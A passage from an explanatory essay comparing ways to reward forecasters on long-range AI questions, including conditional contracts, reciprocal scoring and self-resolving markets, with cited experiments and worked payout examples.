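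Suppose the indicator has a 40% chance, and the milestone has a 60% chance if the indicator happens and 20% if it doesn't. The milestone's overall chance is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 36%. When the indicator settles, the forecast should move to 60% or 20%.

Even this informative indicator would leave most of the uncertainty. The expected Brier score of the 36% forecast is 0.36 × 0.64 = 0.230 before the indicator settles and averages 0.192 afterwards, about a sixth lower. If the milestone's chance were 45% with the indicator and 30% without it, the score would improve by only about 2%. Contracts on which company leads a ranking this month may be closer to the second case, since they depend little on the overall pace of AI progress.

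A conditional contract rewards traders for judging this link, which indicator contracts don't do. It pays $1 if the milestone happens by 2036, but traders get their money back if the indicator hasn't happened by 2028. A price of 60 cents then estimates a 60% chance of the milestone given the indicator, though the long wait for payment distorts the price as usual.

If the indicator does happen, traders must still wait until 2036. The exchange could instead pay them in 2028, using the price of an ordinary 2036 contract at that time, but they would then be predicting another market's price, as in the chain.

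Conditional prices can also mislead people who want to choose a policy. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) give the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster might expect more deaths under a mandate even though she thinks masks save lives, because governments are most likely to act when an outbreak is severe. An indicator used only for forecasting doesn't need to cause the milestone, but a price on "AGI by 2036 if the government restricts large training runs" would be much harder to use to guide policy, because governments may impose restrictions when AI is advancing fastest.

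*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) reviews ways to reward forecasters when nobody can check the answer. One of them, choice-matching, is another use of indicators. Forecasters choose an answer to a distant question and also forecast a nearby event. Their pay depends partly on their own accuracy on the nearby event and partly on the average accuracy of everyone who chose the same distant answer. In the review's example, the distant question is about fusion power in 2100 and the nearby event is a fusion milestone in 2030. A sceptic who claimed to expect plenty of fusion power in 2100 would tie part of her pay to optimists' forecasts for 2030, which she expects to be inaccurate.

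The method fails if people disagree about how the two questions are related. The review describes a survey in Warsaw that paired support for solar panels with donations to reforestation. Only 54% of respondents thought that people who favoured one would favour the other, and 25% thought the reverse. Questions about AI could have the same problem, because someone might expect impressive benchmark scores by 2028 and still doubt that AGI will follow.

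### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into separate groups and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other group's median. The score doesn't depend on the real outcome, so she can be paid as soon as both groups finish. If she believes the others are trying to be accurate, her best guess at their median should usually be her own best estimate of the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a column by Scott Alexander, describes the accurate answer as the natural one for forecasters to converge on.

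But forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could also settle on a poorly researched answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all answer zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, then once all three give the same answer, none of them gains by being the only one to change it. The carefully modelled answer becomes the only stable one if at least one forecaster always works hard, the others know this, and everyone expects careful researchers to reach similar conclusions.

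Private information is also a problem, because a forecaster who has read an obscure but important article should ignore it if she expects the other group to miss it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

Reciprocal scoring works for published facts but not for an unpopular interpretation of them. In July 2021, the median forecast for an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was 2043. If organisers had used reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who expected the correct year, 2025, would have scored better by answering 2043, assuming the other group thought like the median forecaster. An ordinary accuracy score would have rewarded her for answering 2025, but only four years later.

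Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 online participants. In early June 2021, the participants answered ten questions about outcomes on 30 June, less than four weeks away, on subjects such as the weather, COVID-19 and share prices. The researchers promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win prizes only by lottery.

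Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring on the participants' central estimates. The median participant's error was 0.52 standard deviations below the lottery group's average under reciprocal scoring and 0.53 below it under ordinary scoring, compared with 0.34 below it in the lottery group itself. When the researchers assessed the full range each person gave, ordinary scoring did somewhat better (0.61 against 0.51, p = 0.03).

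This was an easier test than a ten-year question would be. The superforecasters whose forecasts others were trying to match were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, so they still had an incentive to be accurate. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* makes the related criticism that participants had a stronger reason to be truthful when predicting a more skilled panel than they would have had when predicting their equals.

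A second study used two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters and paid each team for predicting the other's estimates. In August 2020 they estimated US deaths from COVID-19 with and without 13 policies. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Nobody can directly check those policy estimates, but the baseline forecasts can be compared with what happened.

| US deaths from COVID-19 | Median forecast | Reported deaths |
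|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 280,000 | Just under 379,000 |
| 2021 | About 110,000 | Just under 317,000 by 29 September |

Epidemics are hard to predict, and the 2020 figure was close to the upper quarter of the forecasters' range. But a method that rewards forecasters for agreeing cannot penalise an error that both groups share, and AI forecasters have made shared errors before.

In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the average difference was small. Karger, Atanasov and Philip Tetlock argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that the method would be worthwhile even if its gains were modest and limited to the next one to five years. Their case is more cautious than one for using the method to forecast when AGI will arrive.

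### Markets that settle on their own final forecast

A self-resolving market also works without knowing the outcome, but people forecast one after another and can see the earlier forecasts. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a version in which each person forecasts once. After each forecast, the market has a small probability α of ending. The last k people get a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

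If the previous forecast was a, a trader changes it to b, and the final forecast is r, she receives

L × (r × ln(b/a) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))).

This is Hanson's market maker, except that a "yes" contract pays r dollars at the end instead of $1 or nothing. With L at 10,000, someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% makes $1,670 if it ends at 80% and loses $872 if it ends back at 50%.

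The final forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts and has information of her own, so her forecast serves as a substitute for the truth. An early trader might exaggerate to influence her. The flat fees reduce this temptation by ensuring that at least k people forecast after any trader whose pay depends on the result. If those people all have independent information, their forecasts should outweigh the exaggeration.

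To pay about 40 people on their forecasts and the last 10 a flat fee, organisers would set α at 1/50, or 2%. A given trader would then have an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of coming before the last ten. The market could finish in days, even for a question about 2036.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest forecasting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. They assume that traders are fully rational, start from the same prior beliefs, and receive pieces of information that are independent once the true answer is given. Each piece must also be informative enough. Traders earn nothing if they all repeat the same number, which makes that outcome less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

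These assumptions are doubtful for AI in 2036. Experts who have read the same papers still disagree, so they don't start from the same beliefs. They also share much of their information, and ten forecasters who rely on the same chart of computing costs would not correct one another's mistakes. Automated traders built on the same model would be even less likely to do so. Srinivasan and colleagues leave to future work the case in which gathering information takes effort and all practical tests of their design.

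Simpler versions have done well in experiments. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020), in *Self-resolving Information Markets*, found that self-resolving and ordinary markets were practically equal in average accuracy, and *Self-resolving information markets: an experimental case study* (2018) reported very similar trading in both. Ahlstrom-Vij attributes this to people telling the truth when they see no clever way to win. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* replies that the price in such a market is a bubble, with no underlying value to hold it in place. Experienced traders with real money at stake might find the clever strategies that experimental subjects missed.

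The accuracy of the replication markets is no evidence of how people behave when they know that only the final price matters. When one of the four projects ran late, its organisers settled the contracts at their final prices, and the markets turned out to be right about 75% of the studies. But the traders had thought they were in an ordinary market.

*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes settling a play-money market by lottery, so that a final price of 70 cents gives "yes" a 70% chance of paying out. The average payout equals the final price, so the lottery adds luck but leaves traders with much the same incentive as paying them that price directly. Traders could also share information by chat.

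Tests of other methods that pay people for predicting one another have had mixed results. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, online workers in one experiment soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more, while those paid a flat fee were more truthful. The game used in that experiment was easy to exploit, and telling the truth took no effort.

In a more encouraging experiment, people tried to identify which of two boxes an experimenter had chosen, and could do unpaid tasks to earn extra clues. Those who bet on the right answer did the most tasks, those who bet on other people's answers did fewer, and those paid a flat fee did the fewest. The extra work improved accuracy. Paying people to agree with others can evidently motivate research, though less strongly than paying them to be right.

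The table compares these methods on a question about 2036.

| Method | What earns money | Capital tied up | What settles it | Tested horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary long-dated market | Being right about the milestone | The stake, for up to ten years unless sold | The milestone | Under two years in Page and Clemen's data |
| Prediction poll | Being right about the milestone | None, but the reward comes late | The milestone | Mostly months |
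| Chain of contracts | Predicting next year's price | The stake, for a year at a time | The next contract's price, until the milestone happens or the last contract ends | No well-documented test |
| Indicator contract | Being right about a nearer event | The stake, until that event settles | The nearer event | The same as for other short contracts |
| Conditional contract | Being right about the milestone if the indicator happens | The stake, until a refund or 2036 | The milestone | No well-documented ten-year test |
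| Reciprocal scoring | Matching the other group's median | None | The other group's forecasts | Under four weeks in the randomised test |
| Self-resolving market | Moving the forecast towards its final value | Any stake, until the market ends | The last forecast | Experiments on simpler versions only |

One study tried to test this kind of scoring for long-term forecasting. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* rejects the study's conclusion because participants forecast worse than random guessing, and because the study inferred long-term accuracy from participants' greater engagement with the method. A proper test would randomly assign forecasters to different methods, ask them all about the same distant events, and keep their answers until those events had happened or their deadlines had passed.
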